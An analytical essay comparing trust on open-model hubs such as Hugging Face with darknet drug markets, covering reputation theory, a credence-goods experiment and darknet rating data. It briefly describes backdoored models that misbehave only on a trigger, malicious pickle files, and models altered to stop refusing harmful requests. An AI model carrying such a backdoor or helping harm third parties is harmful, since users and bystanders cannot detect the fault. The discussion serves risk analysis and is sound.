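# Can Reputation Systems Replace Regulation in Vouching for Open AI Models?

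## Two markets where strangers must trust the seller

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are published. People usually get these models from a model hub, a website where anyone can publish or download them. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. No official body checks most of the models there before they are uploaded, so downloaders rely on two other kinds of evidence. Reputation signals are public traces of what other users did or thought, such as likes, download counts and a place on the trending list. Provenance signals are evidence of who published a file, what they made it from and whether anyone has altered it since.

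Model hubs are too young for their record alone to show whether such signals could replace regulation. Darknet markets have a longer record. They are websites, reached through anonymity software, where many sellers offer mostly illegal goods, especially drugs, for cryptocurrency. Silk Road, the first big one, opened in 2011. Police shut it down in 2013, and its successors copied its design. Buyers on these markets have no court, inspector or licensing office to turn to, and can rely only on ratings much like Amazon's. If ratings alone can ensure the quality of goods, we should see evidence of it in these markets.

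### One purchase on a darknet market

Agora ran from late 2013 to August 2015 and was the largest darknet market when it closed. Janetos and Tilly (2017) collected 572,266 reviews from the site, and their paper, *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, describes how sales there worked.

The buyer wants five ecstasy pills. They open the site through Tor, a network that hides who is visiting what by relaying traffic through several computers. Thieves put up fake copies of markets to steal passwords and money. *A qualitative mapping of Darkweb marketplaces* (2021), a survey of 41 markets, reports that market operators therefore publish a list of their genuine addresses, signed with a secret cryptographic key, and that careful users check the signature.

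A search brings up listings, each with a price, a shipping origin, and the vendor's average rating and number of past sales. Vendors, as sellers on darknet markets are called, use pseudonyms. The order of the listings matters too. White House Market, a later site in the same survey, gave higher placement to its 20 top-selling vendors of the past 45 days and let vendors bid for eight featured spots each week.

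One listing offers pills with 120 milligrams of MDMA, the active drug. The buyer cannot check the dose. They can read the reviews, but nearly all vendors look excellent, with an average rating of 4.93 out of 5 in Janetos and Tilly's data.

The buyer pays in bitcoin, and the market holds the money in escrow until the goods arrive. The vendor receives a postal address and sends the pills by ordinary mail in disguised packaging. When they arrive, the buyer marks the order complete and the market pays the vendor. If the buyer does nothing, the market pays the vendor anyway after a few weeks. A buyer with a complaint could ask Agora's staff to mediate, which Janetos and Tilly believe seldom happened. Finally, the buyer leaves a score from 0 to 5, and perhaps a comment, for the next customer to read.

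Escrow gives the buyer some leverage. As Barratt, Coomber and colleagues note in *How accurate are drug cryptomarket listings* (2024), a dissatisfied customer can dispute the payment and post a bad review, so vendors ask buyers to contact them first. This probably improves service, but it also means that some complaints never appear in the reviews.

This arrangement does not fully protect buyers. Many vendors told customers to "finalize early", which means releasing the payment before the vendor has shipped anything. *Measuring the Demand Effects of Formal and Informal Communication* (2018) reports that vendors commonly required a five-star review on such orders. *Traveling the Silk Road* (2012) examined 184,804 pieces of feedback and found 20,884 that mentioned finalizing early, of which only 342 gave one or two stars. It interprets this as a sign that established vendors did not abuse the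 practice. If Silk Road's buyers were under similar pressure to give five stars, however, the scarcity of low ratings is weak evidence that vendors were honest. The same study suggests that most scams happened in deals outside escrow, which left no feedback.

Vendors can also open false accounts to praise themselves, a problem that *Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs* attributes to the anonymity of everyone involved. The market's operators also hold everyone's money. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then Agora's main rival, carried out what traders call an exit scam, disappearing with about $34 million by the estimate in Eschenbaum and Liebert's *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021).

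### One download from Hugging Face

Hugging Face started in New York in 2016 as a chatbot maker and became a place to share models. It hosted over 300,000 models in August 2023, according to Gorwa and Veale (2024) in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. Three years later it had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, according to Huang (2026), the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. His *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion.

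Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed, though some press coverage treats it as done. As of December 4, 2026, Nvidia still planned to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). Huang promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and every make of chip. He also says Nvidia is the largest contributor of models and data to the hub, so the sale would make one of the hub's biggest suppliers its owner.

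Now suppose someone wants a chat model to run on their own computer. They search for a name or look through the trending page. Each result shows the publisher's account name, then the model's name. Clicking on a result opens the model card, which can be informative but is written by the seller, in this case the publisher. It describes what the model is for, how the publisher trained it, and what it does badly.

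The likes and the download count appear near the top of the page. A like takes one click, and the person clicking need not have run the model. EconoTimes reported that Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, drew more than 13,000 likes in its first month and became the most-liked model on the hub in September 2026. The download count measures how often people and automated programs fetched the files, not how many people were satisfied.

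The publisher may be a large company, a university or somebody using a nickname, and is often not the model's original maker. Volunteers and small outfits compress popular models to fit home computers, or adapt them for special uses, then publish the results under their own accounts. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download logs, found that among models published in the year to August 2025, the account with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models. It had 16.4% of downloads, against 9.6% for the Chinese company DeepSeek. So a user who searches for a famous model may well download a stranger's copy.

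Hugging Face automatically scans uploaded files for malware and shows the result beside each file. The user then downloads the model and uses a program to load its parameters into memory. A file in the older "pickle" format contains instructions for rebuilding data, and these instructions can include running any command on the user's machine. The newer "safetensors" format holds only numbers and their labels. Some models also need code from the publisher's page, which runs on the user's computer if the user permits it.

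After a user downloads a model, the hub holds no money in escrow, requires no confirmation of delivery, and does not request a rating. Unhappy users can post on the model's discussion page. Anyone who has glanced at a model's page can like it, whereas a darknet rating at least follows a purchase.

### Four ways for a model to be safe

People who call a downloaded model "safe" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on another. Four properties need separate treatment:

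1. Safe loading: opening the file does not attack the user's computer. A malicious file can steal passwords or give an outsider control of the machine before the user has typed a single question.
2. Identity: the model matches its name. A page with a famous model's name on it should hold that model, with no changes except those the publisher admits to.
3. No hidden behaviour: the model has no concealed harmful habit. The main worry is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A coding model might write sound programs for a year and slip in a security hole whenever a certain company's name comes up.
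4. No help with harm: the model does not help its user hurt other people.

The properties differ in how much a user can learn about them from use. Someone who works with a model for a week will often notice if it is much weaker than the one they thought they had. Economists call a product an experience good if the buyer can judge it only after using it. A backdoor is harder to detect, because a user who never meets the trigger never finds out. The absence of hidden behaviour is therefore a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after use. Users can review only what they notice, so ratings are a weaker check on hidden behaviour.

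Help with harm is a different problem because the person who suffers is not the customer. Some downloaders want a model that refuses nothing, and uncensored models, which have been altered to stop refusing harmful requests, are easy to find on Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July 2026. The hub's content policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October the company took down one whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber", but other unrestricted models by the same publisher stayed up. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". That may be so, but the likes on such a model come from people who got their answers and don't reflect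 the harm those answers did to others.

When a hub does act on this fourth property, its staff decide and the ratings play little part. Gorwa and Veale describe an early case from 2022, when a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered it. The company's chief executive at first offered to leave the model up with more disclaimers and without the one-click demo, but the staff later blocked it entirely.

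Evidence from drug markets is most relevant to identity (are the pills MDMA?) and hidden contents (what else is in them?). It is much less relevant to third-party harm, because drug buyers review what they received, not what happened to anyone else.

### What would count as a substitute

Regulatory assurance is confidence based on legal duties, official or accredited checks, and penalties for failing them. Reputation and provenance would substitute for it if they gave a downloader comparable confidence in each of the four properties without those duties, checks or penalties.

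"Comparable" is a fair standard because regulated goods also turn out bad sometimes, so ratings should not have to be perfect. "Each" makes the test harder, because a hub could do very well on identity and have almost nothing to offer on backdoors, and an average would hide that. Private checks, such as a malware scan that Hugging Face chooses to run or a signature that a publisher chooses to add, count as reputation and provenance as long as no law requires them.

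Continued trade is also not enough to show that sellers deserve the trust buyers place in them. People can trade happily for years in goods that fall short of their labels, provided that the goods are tolerable and the alternatives look worse. Judging whether the sellers are trustworthy therefore requires separate evidence about the goods.

### Where the comparison is weak

Because models are free, their publishers lack the most ordinary motive for cheating. A drug vendor saves money by diluting the product, but a model publisher saves nothing by spoiling a copy. Free models also weaken the effect of reputation, which works largely through what a seller stands to lose, because a publisher who charges nothing has no sales income at risk. The remaining threat is deliberate attackers, who want access to other people's computers and may need to succeed only once.

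Model hubs have an advantage over drug markets because copies of a model are identical. Barratt and colleagues report two police purchases of heroin from the same listing, one month apart. One sample was 18% heroin and the other 73%, so a good review of the first purchase was no guide to the second. Everyone who downloads a given version of a model gets the same file, so one competent examination can serve all of them. The advantage holds only as long as users stick to the version that somebody examined, since a publisher can put a new file under the old name. Identical copying also means that a bad file reaches every user unaltered.

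Anyone can examine a model file before loading it, whereas drug buyers rarely have a laboratory. Most drug vendors also lack reliable testing equipment, so even an honest vendor may advertise a purity they have only guessed at. Inspection is therefore a large advantage over drugs for checking that a file is safe to load and is the model it is labelled as. It helps much less with detecting hidden behaviour, because a model consists of millions or billions of numbers and nobody can simply read off what they will do.

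Many publishers are known companies with reputations to protect outside the hub, while a pseudonymous darknet vendor has no comparable reputation at stake. This also favours the hubs, but only for part of their traffic. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that, among models published in the year to August 2025, those from unaffiliated users received 33.8% of downloads. The darknet comparison is much closer for these models.

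The last difference is how far the law reaches. Europol and police in 14 countries arrested 354 darknet vendors and buyers between May 2025 and October 2026 (Zorz, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*, 2026). The operation pursued people from five markets that had already closed, one of which, Archetyp, had more than 600,000 users by Europol's count (Lahousse, *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*, 2026). So the law threatens both sides of a drug deal but reaches few of them, and it offers nothing to a buyer whose pills were weak. Hugging Face is a registered company, so courts can reach it, as they can many of its publishers, and a person who uploads malware risks prosecution. This makes hubs safer to use, but it also makes the evidence from them harder to interpret. If hubs turn out to have few bad models, the law may be part of the reason, whereas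 good drugs on a darknet market would be much harder to explain that way.

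## When reputation can keep a seller honest: theory and laboratory experiments

Ratings give a seller a reason to behave well by making future income depend on present conduct. They can also steer customers toward sellers who would have been honest anyway, but if a market relies on ratings alone, they must also restrain sellers who would otherwise cheat. Economists have worked out when ratings can restrain a seller who cares only about money.

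### The honesty condition

Suppose a seller makes a profit of m in every period in which they deliver what they promised. They could gain an extra g by cheating once, perhaps by diluting the product. Buyers find out with probability q, and if they do, nobody buys from this seller again. A dollar next period is worth d dollars to the seller today, where d is between 0 and 1 and is lower for impatient sellers and for those who may soon be out of business.

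An honest business is then worth

V = m + dm + d²m + … = m / (1 − d).

A seller who stays honest gets m now and a business worth dV from the next period on. A seller who cheats once gets m + g now, but keeps the business only if nobody notices, so its expected value falls to (1 − q)dV. Comparing the two, honesty pays if

g ≤ q × d × V.

The right-hand side is what the seller can expect to lose by cheating. With m = 100 and d = 0.9, V is 1,000. If buyers catch 90% of cheats, the threat of losing the business deters any gain up to 810, or about eight periods' profit. If they catch 1%, it deters only gains up to 9. The seller has just as much to lose in both cases, but cheating for a gain of 50 would lose money on average in the first market and make money in the second, where the seller could expect to cheat about 100 times before anyone noticed.

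### Why honesty has to be profitable

This condition is a simplified version of older models of product quality. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) assumes that customers share information at no cost, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all of them, and q is 1. It shows that reputation still can't keep sellers honest in a textbook competitive market, where the price falls until it just covers costs. Then m and V are both zero, and a cheat loses nothing when the customers leave. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the quality they can check before buying.

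Sellers in the model keep supplying high quality only if its price stays far enough above its cost. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that consumers pay to make sellers keep their promises. Such profits would normally attract competitors, but in their account firms compete them away by spending on things that become worthless if the firm loses its reputation, such as advertising or an expensive sign. This spending acts as collateral because a firm recovers it only through years of honest sales.

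Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that became *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), gives a formula for the price:

price = c + r(c − c₀).

Here c is the cost of making the promised quality, c₀ is the cost of the worst quality the seller could pass off in its place, and r is the interest rate per period. This is the honesty condition with q equal to 1 and the price just high enough to satisfy it. If cheating saves 50 per sale and d is 0.9, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 11%, a profit of about 5.60 per sale keeps the seller honest.

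Shapiro also considers buyers who sometimes fail to notice bad quality, since some things, such as safety features, are hard to judge even after purchase. The premium must then be divided by q, the probability that buyers notice. If they notice one cheat in a hundred, the seller needs a profit of about 556 per sale to resist saving 50 by cheating. Few buyers would pay that, so the high-quality version would probably disappear. Whether darknet buyers pay any premium for reputation is disputed. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) lists studies on both sides.

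In this model, regulation helps reputation work. A legal minimum standard raises c₀, because the worst product on the market is now better and costs more to make. Cheating therefore saves less, and the premium needed to prevent it falls. Shapiro counts this as a benefit to buyers of high-quality goods, to be weighed against the loss to people who wanted something cheaper than the law now allows. Removing the minimum would raise the prices honest sellers need to charge.

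### What buyers can notice

The size of q depends largely on the kind of product. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished between goods that buyers can judge by inspection, now called search goods, and experience goods. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, wine as an example of an experience good, and car repairs and medical treatment as examples of credence goods.

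A search good hardly needs a reputation system. Buyers can inspect it before they buy and refuse it if it is bad, so the seller gains little by cheating.

With an experience good, the seller can fool each customer once. Reputation works well here if customers notice and tell others, and if the seller wants to stay in business. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that even when buyers judge quality imperfectly after use, better firms end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

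Reputation disciplines sellers less when customers cannot easily tell others about them. *A structural model of the retail market for illicit drugs* treats crack cocaine as an experience good whose sellers choose between cheating first-time buyers and offering better drugs so that buyers return, and both kinds of seller survive. The model, fitted to actual purchases, implies that if legal regulation made purity observable, average purity would rise by about 20% and its spread would shrink by about 80%. Nobody has tested this prediction, and it concerns a trade without public ratings, but it suggests that repeat business alone leaves quality very uneven.

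Credence goods lower q directly, and collecting more reviews doesn't help, because ten thousand people who can't tell whether a model contains a backdoor know no more about it than one person does. Late detection also weakens the deterrent. If buyers in the example catch 90% of cheats but take 20 periods to do so, the deterrent falls from 810 to about 109, because the seller keeps the profits in the meantime and discounts the eventual loss.

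Most drug sellers, like their buyers, don't know the quality in advance, so the drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins called drugs "double experience goods", a term that Barratt and colleagues adopt. A vendor who bought a weak batch in good faith may get the same bad review as one who diluted a strong batch.

These mistaken punishments weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose buyers wrongly abandon an honest seller one time in ten. In the running example, V drops from 1,000 to about 526 because honest businesses now sometimes fail by chance. Cheating also adds less to the risk of being abandoned, raising it to 90% from 10% rather than from zero. Together these changes cut the largest gain that reputation can deter from 810 to about 379. A seller may still respond by finding a better supplier or testing the goods, which would help buyers. But reputation cannot make sellers disclose what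 they don't know. The same problem arises when someone republishes another developer's model without noticing a fault in it.

### A laboratory market for repairs

Dulleck and colleagues tested how well reputation works for credence goods by paying 936 students to trade in a computerised market. The game resembled a visit to a garage. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap repair or an expensive one, and didn't know which. The seller posted a price for each repair. If the buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned which repair the buyer needed, then chose which one to carry out and which price to charge.

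The cheap repair cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. A repair that worked was worth 10 points to the buyer, and one that failed was worth nothing. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points. The students played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. They could convert their points into euros at the end, and earned 14 euros on average.

The experiment switched four features on and off, which gave 16 versions of the market:

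- With liability, the seller had to provide a repair that worked.
- With verifiability, the buyer could see which repair the seller had carried out, and the seller had to charge the price for that one.
- With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- With competition, buyers could compare the prices of all four sellers and choose one.

The table gives the results most relevant to ratings. "Cheated" is the share of buyers who needed the expensive repair but got the cheap one, and "gains achieved" is the share of the possible benefit from trading that the group obtained.

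| Features switched on | Buyers who traded | Cheated | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Verifiability and reputation | 60% | 38% | 30% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 84% |

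Reputation alone made buyers more willing to trade without making sellers provide better repairs. It did reduce overcharging, where a seller does the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one, from 88% to 62% of the cases where it was possible. But buyers in that market averaged 0.75 points a round, less than half of what they would have earned by not trading. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that letting sellers build a reputation may even harm buyers by making them too trusting.

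When verifiability was combined with reputation and competition, buyers could see what they had received, remember who had provided it and go elsewhere. The rate of cheating was 36%, against 60% with verifiability alone. This version is closest to a model hub where users can check a file's origin and compare publishers, but it produced only a little over half the gains that liability did.

The table is limited evidence about rating systems because the buyers remembered only their own dealings, whereas a rating site pools everyone's. Dulleck and colleagues leave open whether public records would have helped more. They report that earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran found large benefits from reputation in a market for experience goods, whether buyers saw only their own history with a seller or everyone's. But buyers in those experiments always knew when they had been cheated, so the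 result may not carry over to markets where buyers can't tell.

Everyone also knew that the game would end after 16 rounds, whereas real sellers rarely have a publicly announced last day. Because the end was known, the standard theory predicted that reputation alone would have no effect.

The experiment made liability unrealistically effective, because the software prevented sellers from providing a repair that failed. Real customers have to sue, prove the fault and collect the money, and Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that courts often cannot verify whether a treatment worked. The experiment therefore compares ordinary reputation with perfectly enforced liability. Prices were also higher under liability, though buyers were still much better off.

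On the other hand, buyers in the experiment could detect a failure more easily than users of a backdoored model could, because anyone whose repair failed found out at the end of the round. If reputation worked poorly in the laboratory, it should work even less well against backdoors.

Money was not the only influence on the students. With no safeguards, more than a quarter of sellers gave every buyer the right repair in all 16 rounds. A similar share provided the cheap repair every time and charged for the expensive one. So many people are more honest than the honesty condition predicts, but a buyer dealing with strangers cannot tell in advance which sellers are honest.

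### New names, last sales and outsiders

The calculation so far assumes that a seller who loses their good name loses the business. Klein and Leffler explicitly assume that a disgraced firm cannot start again in the same industry under another name, but online it often can.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a community of strangers who meet in random pairs and either cooperate or take advantage of each other. Everyone can see the full record attached to a name. If people have to keep their names, everyone can cooperate indefinitely, because others will punish a cheat at the next meeting. But a cheat who can get a new name for free escapes punishment, because others can't tell the cheat from a real newcomer.

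In principle, the whole group could deter cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. But one malicious member, or one person who pressed the wrong key, would then end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick proved that once such accidents are possible, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than one that distrusts all newcomers, who have to accept bad treatment until they have built up a record.

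A caught seller who can start again under a new name loses only the difference in value between the established name and the new one. If N is the value of starting again, the honesty condition becomes g ≤ q × d × (V − N). With V at 1,000, N at 800 and q at 0.9, the largest gain deterred drops from 810 to 162. If buyers treat newcomers the same as veterans, N equals V and reputation no longer deters cheating.

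Treating newcomers worse until they build a good record deters sellers from abandoning a bad reputation and starting over, but it also penalizes honest newcomers. Eschenbaum and Liebert found this penalty on darknet markets, where vendors forced to open new accounts after Evolution closed took about three months to recover their ratings and prices. An entry fee would provide the same deterrent faster, but would exclude people who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick instead propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community, from an intermediary who doesn't reveal who they are. People could then stay anonymous but couldn't shed a bad record, provided that the intermediary can tell them apart.

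Sellers can also escape punishment by leaving. A seller making its last sale has no future business to lose, so q × d × V is zero no matter how observant the buyers are. Klein and Leffler point out that a publicly known closing date undermines honesty in earlier sales too. Buyers won't pay for quality in the last period, so the seller has no reason to be honest in the one before, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the date prevents this unravelling, and a high enough premium can again keep most sales honest.

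A seller may know its last day of trading when the buyers don't. The operators of Evolution chose theirs, and their gain from cheating, g, was then all the money in their customers' accounts. A trusted market attracts larger deposits, so a good reputation increases both the temptation to steal them and the value of staying open. Police pressure also makes cheating more tempting, because it makes the future less certain. If a vendor thinks there is an even chance of being out of business next period, and d falls to 0.5, the threat of lost sales deters cheating only for gains up to 90.

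The condition can't be met for harm to people outside the sale, because the victims don't write the reviews and q is therefore zero. A larger business or a longer record doesn't change this. If customers want the harmful feature, a seller who refuses to supply it earns less.

### When the product is free

For a publisher who gives a model away, m has to come from something other than sales of the model, such as standing among other developers, job offers, consulting work, or later sales of a paid product. These can be worth a great deal. Klein and Leffler treat free samples as an investment in a brand, because a firm that gives away something costly must expect to earn the money back from satisfied customers. They also argue that a firm with many products puts all of them at risk if customers respond to one bad product by avoiding the rest. A large company that releases an open-weight model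 is in this position.

A large enough stake can deter cheating even when detection is poor. In the running example, a business worth 1,000 deters a seller from cheating for a gain of 810 when buyers catch 90% of cheats. If they catch only 1%, the business has to be worth 90,000. Some companies have that much to lose, which is a reasonable argument for trusting them more than a stranger with similar download numbers. The argument holds only if they have nothing comparably large to gain, and it covers only deliberate cheating, since a company can also release a fault it doesn't know about.

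A hobbyist who publishes under a nickname has less at stake. If they hope their models will get them hired, they have good reason not to publish a mislabelled file that users will expose within days. They have little reason to avoid a fault that users almost never notice, and even less if they can discard the nickname and start again.

Copying also makes cheating more attractive. Klein and Leffler expect brand names to work badly when a cheat can expand output greatly at little extra cost, because the seller can profit from the same deception many times before buyers react. Their example is money, which costs almost nothing to print. A model file also costs almost nothing to copy, and a popular one can reach thousands of computers before the first complaint.

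An attacker who opens an account only to spread a malicious file expects no job or later sales from it, so V is zero and any gain makes the attack worthwhile. Ratings can still delay the attacker if users avoid unknown publishers, because the attacker must then spend time building a record or find a way to borrow someone else's. Attackers will make that effort if the target is valuable enough.

A legal penalty can deter an attacker who has no business to lose. If F is the attacker's loss from punishment, and those who detect the attack can also find the person responsible, the condition becomes g ≤ q × (dV + F), which can hold even when V is zero. But deterrence still depends on q. If only one attack in a hundred leads to punishment, the penalty has to be at least 100 times the gain, so threatening people who hide faults in models achieves little unless somebody can find the faults.

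## Sales data: what darknet ratings reward and predict

Anyone with an account can see a darknet market's prices, ratings and reviews, so researchers can collect them with automated programs and measure fairly well how much a vendor loses from a bad record. It is harder to tell how much bad conduct gets recorded.

### Nearly every rating is excellent

Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin (2017), in *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets*, collected data on more than 1.5 million rated drug sales. Depending on the market, 94.5% to 96.9% of the ratings were positive and 1.2% to 2.9% were negative. Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust* reports that 97.8% of ratings on the original Silk Road were four or five stars. Holtkamp and colleagues found perfect scores on 90.7% of transactions on Silk Road 3.1, a later market that reused the name.

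Ratings on legal sites are similarly positive. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which buyers rated only 0.3% of sales negatively. Darknet vendors also know their buyers' addresses, and Eschenbaum and Liebert suspect that fear of retaliation pushes ratings up further.

Nearly all vendors score close to the maximum, so buyers have to compare them by small differences. Eschenbaum and Liebert put ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that new and established vendors typically differed by only two or three points. A score of 99.5 put a vendor in the top half, while 93 put one in the bottom 15%. A new buyer would probably think 93 was very good, though regular buyers can learn that it is poor. Buyers can still use inflated ratings to rank vendors, but a handful of reviews can change the ranking.

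Bhaskar and colleagues sorted 32,574 negative ratings, first by keyword search and then by hand. Delivery problems accounted for 60.2%, scams for 28.7% and product quality for only 6.6%. Quality complaints made up roughly one or two in every thousand of all ratings, positive and negative.

Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that few of the drugs were of poor quality. But we would see the same pattern if buyers seldom recognised poor drugs. Buyers notice when a parcel never arrives, but they could easily miss that a pill contains 90 milligrams of MDMA instead of the promised 120. The chance of detection, q, is therefore high for missing parcels and unknown for purity.

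### What vendors lost when their ratings disappeared

Comparing the prices of well-rated and badly rated vendors is a poor way to measure what a rating is worth. The two groups differ in other ways, and prices also affect ratings, because buyers who paid a lot may expect more and review more harshly. A better test would use cases where vendors lost their ratings for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

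Evolution's closure provided one, because vendors who had sold only there and moved to Agora had to start again without their ratings. About a tenth of them made the move. Eschenbaum and Liebert could still recognise them by their public encryption keys, the long strings of characters that every vendor posts so that buyers can send their addresses privately.

The study tracked the price of each item (one drug in one quantity from one vendor) before and after the closure. It used vendors already on Agora as a comparison group to account for price changes that affected everyone. The analysis covers cannabis, cocaine and amphetamine but omits MDMA, partly because sellers generally exaggerate the dose in their pills, a hint that ratings did not keep them fully honest.

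The vendors who moved had been among the best rated on Evolution, and they restarted near the bottom on Agora. Their prices fell gradually and were about 9% lower after seven to nine weeks. Cocaine prices fell by up to 13%. The recovery took 12 or 13 weeks. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate that lower prices cost the average vendor $4,800 over this period, or $2,900 counting only sales that left a review.

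This is a rough measure of V − N, the gap in value between an established name and a new one, and it isn't very large. These vendors' average order was worth about $255, so a vendor could make up the loss of an established name by taking payment for 19 orders and shipping nothing, or perhaps twice that many if the drugs cost half of what they sell for. The study's figures imply that the vendors had been taking about 70 orders a week.

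A vendor who cheated would probably lose more than $4,800, because they would have to hide their link to the old account. The vendors from Evolution had done nothing wrong, and old customers could recognise them by their keys. The estimate also leaves out any lost sales. Eschenbaum and Liebert report no change in the rate of sales, but by their own counts the vendors received about 40 reviews a week before the closure and fewer than 20 a week in the ten weeks after it.

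On the other hand, even an honest vendor's darknet reputation doesn't last long. In *Reputation transferability across contexts*, Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020) note that these markets rarely operate for more than a year, so a vendor loses less by cheating.

Eschenbaum and Liebert also used the closure to estimate how strongly prices respond to ratings. They found an elasticity of about 1, meaning that a 1% higher rating raised the price by about 1%. But the standard error is 0.55, so the data are compatible with an elasticity anywhere from roughly zero to 2, and the estimates for the three drugs were not statistically significant individually.

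From this elasticity they calculated how much a good reputation is worth to an established vendor. The vendors' ratings had been 8.8% higher before the closure than just after it. With an elasticity of 1, that difference is worth 8.8% of a $255 order, or about $22. At 40 reviewed orders a week, the total is about $900. Using estimated sales instead of reviews raises it to $1,650 a week.

That is far more than the $4,800 lost over 12 weeks, or $400 a week. The larger figure is for a busy vendor who keeps a newcomer's rating, while the real vendors regained their ratings and sold less in the meantime. The calculation also assumes that moving to Agora affected prices only through the rating. If vendors cut their prices to win customers on an unfamiliar site, some of the effect was due to that decision.

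### Why other studies find smaller effects

When Eschenbaum and Liebert ignored the closure and checked only whether prices rose and fell with ratings, the elasticity dropped from about 1 to 0.006. Other researchers have mostly had to rely on comparisons of this kind. Eschenbaum and Liebert report that Espinosa (2019), in *Scamming and the Reputation of Drug Dealers on Darknet Markets*, found that 10% more positive evaluations went with prices only 0.3% to 0.6% higher. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, found that better-rated sellers charged more, and concluded that a market can work without legal institutions or social ties between traders. Holtkamp and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found that a good reputation had a positive effect on price overall, although about 41% of the studies in it showed no effect or a negative one.

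The simple comparisons may understate the effect for the reasons given above. But the vendors from Evolution lost both their scores and the sales counts on their listings, which went back to zero. Some of the 9% is probably because they looked new, an effect that a study of small differences between established vendors would not measure.

The effect of reputation on price also depends on the type of drug. Holtkamp and colleagues studied 10,465 exchanges between 82 vendors and 4,809 buyers on Silk Road 3.1 from January 2017 to February 2018. They measured reputation as the share of a vendor's reviews with five stars, and found no detectable effect on price across all drugs. But each additional percentage point of five-star reviews raised the price of non-prescription drugs by about 0.7% relative to prescription drugs. Favourable written comments had a similar effect, even though about 70%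 of the reviews had no text.

Holtkamp and colleagues' explanation is that buyers can partly check a prescription pill before they pay. Silk Road 3.1 required photographs, and a factory-made tablet has a known shape, colour and stamp. A bag of powder has no such marks, so the buyer depends more on other people's opinions. The theory of search and experience goods would predict this. The researchers also expected ratings to matter more for drugs with harsher criminal penalties, but found no consistent pattern.

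A bad rating may hurt a vendor's sales more than their prices. Bhaskar and colleagues compared each vendor's sales from month to month and found that if 10% of a vendor's ratings in one month were negative, sales were about 20% lower in the next. Vendors with poor records were also more likely to leave the market. Because the study compares vendors with themselves, permanent differences between vendors can't explain the drop in sales, but temporary problems could. For example, a vendor who is running out of stock will ship late, collect complaints and sell less the following month, even if nobody reads the complaints.

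Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that vendors who upset their customers lose business, though how much is uncertain.

### Which vendors last, and which are about to vanish

Espinosa used every offer on the market Hansa on one day in March 2017 to estimate how often sellers of three types of drug shipped their orders. The estimated probability that a randomly chosen seller would ship was over 83%. This isn't directly comparable with the share of positive ratings, about 95%, because it counts a vendor with three sales as heavily as one with three thousand, while most reviews come from customers of the busy vendors.

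Cuevas and Christin (2024), in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, examined eight markets that operated between 2011 and 2023, from Silk Road to Nemesis. The smallest had 372 vendors and the largest, AlphaBay, had 6,101. Cuevas and Christin counted a vendor as gone after their last observed sale, and estimated how ratings relate to the hazard, the rate at which active vendors stop trading. They controlled for each vendor's wealth, the kind of goods they sold and whether they also traded on other markets.

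An extra star in the average rating was associated with a 31% to 64% lower hazard, and the result was statistically significant on every market except Pandora. On five of the markets, having traded elsewhere was associated with a 32% to 41% lower hazard.

Almost all vendors have more than four and a half stars, so a whole star is an enormous difference. On Silk Road, where an extra star halved the hazard, an extra tenth of a star would lower it by only about 7%. The analysis also uses each vendor's average over their whole career, including the final weeks, when a vendor who has stopped shipping and kept the money will collect one-star reviews. A low average can therefore be linked to a vendor's disappearance even if buyers could not have predicted it from the earlier ratings.

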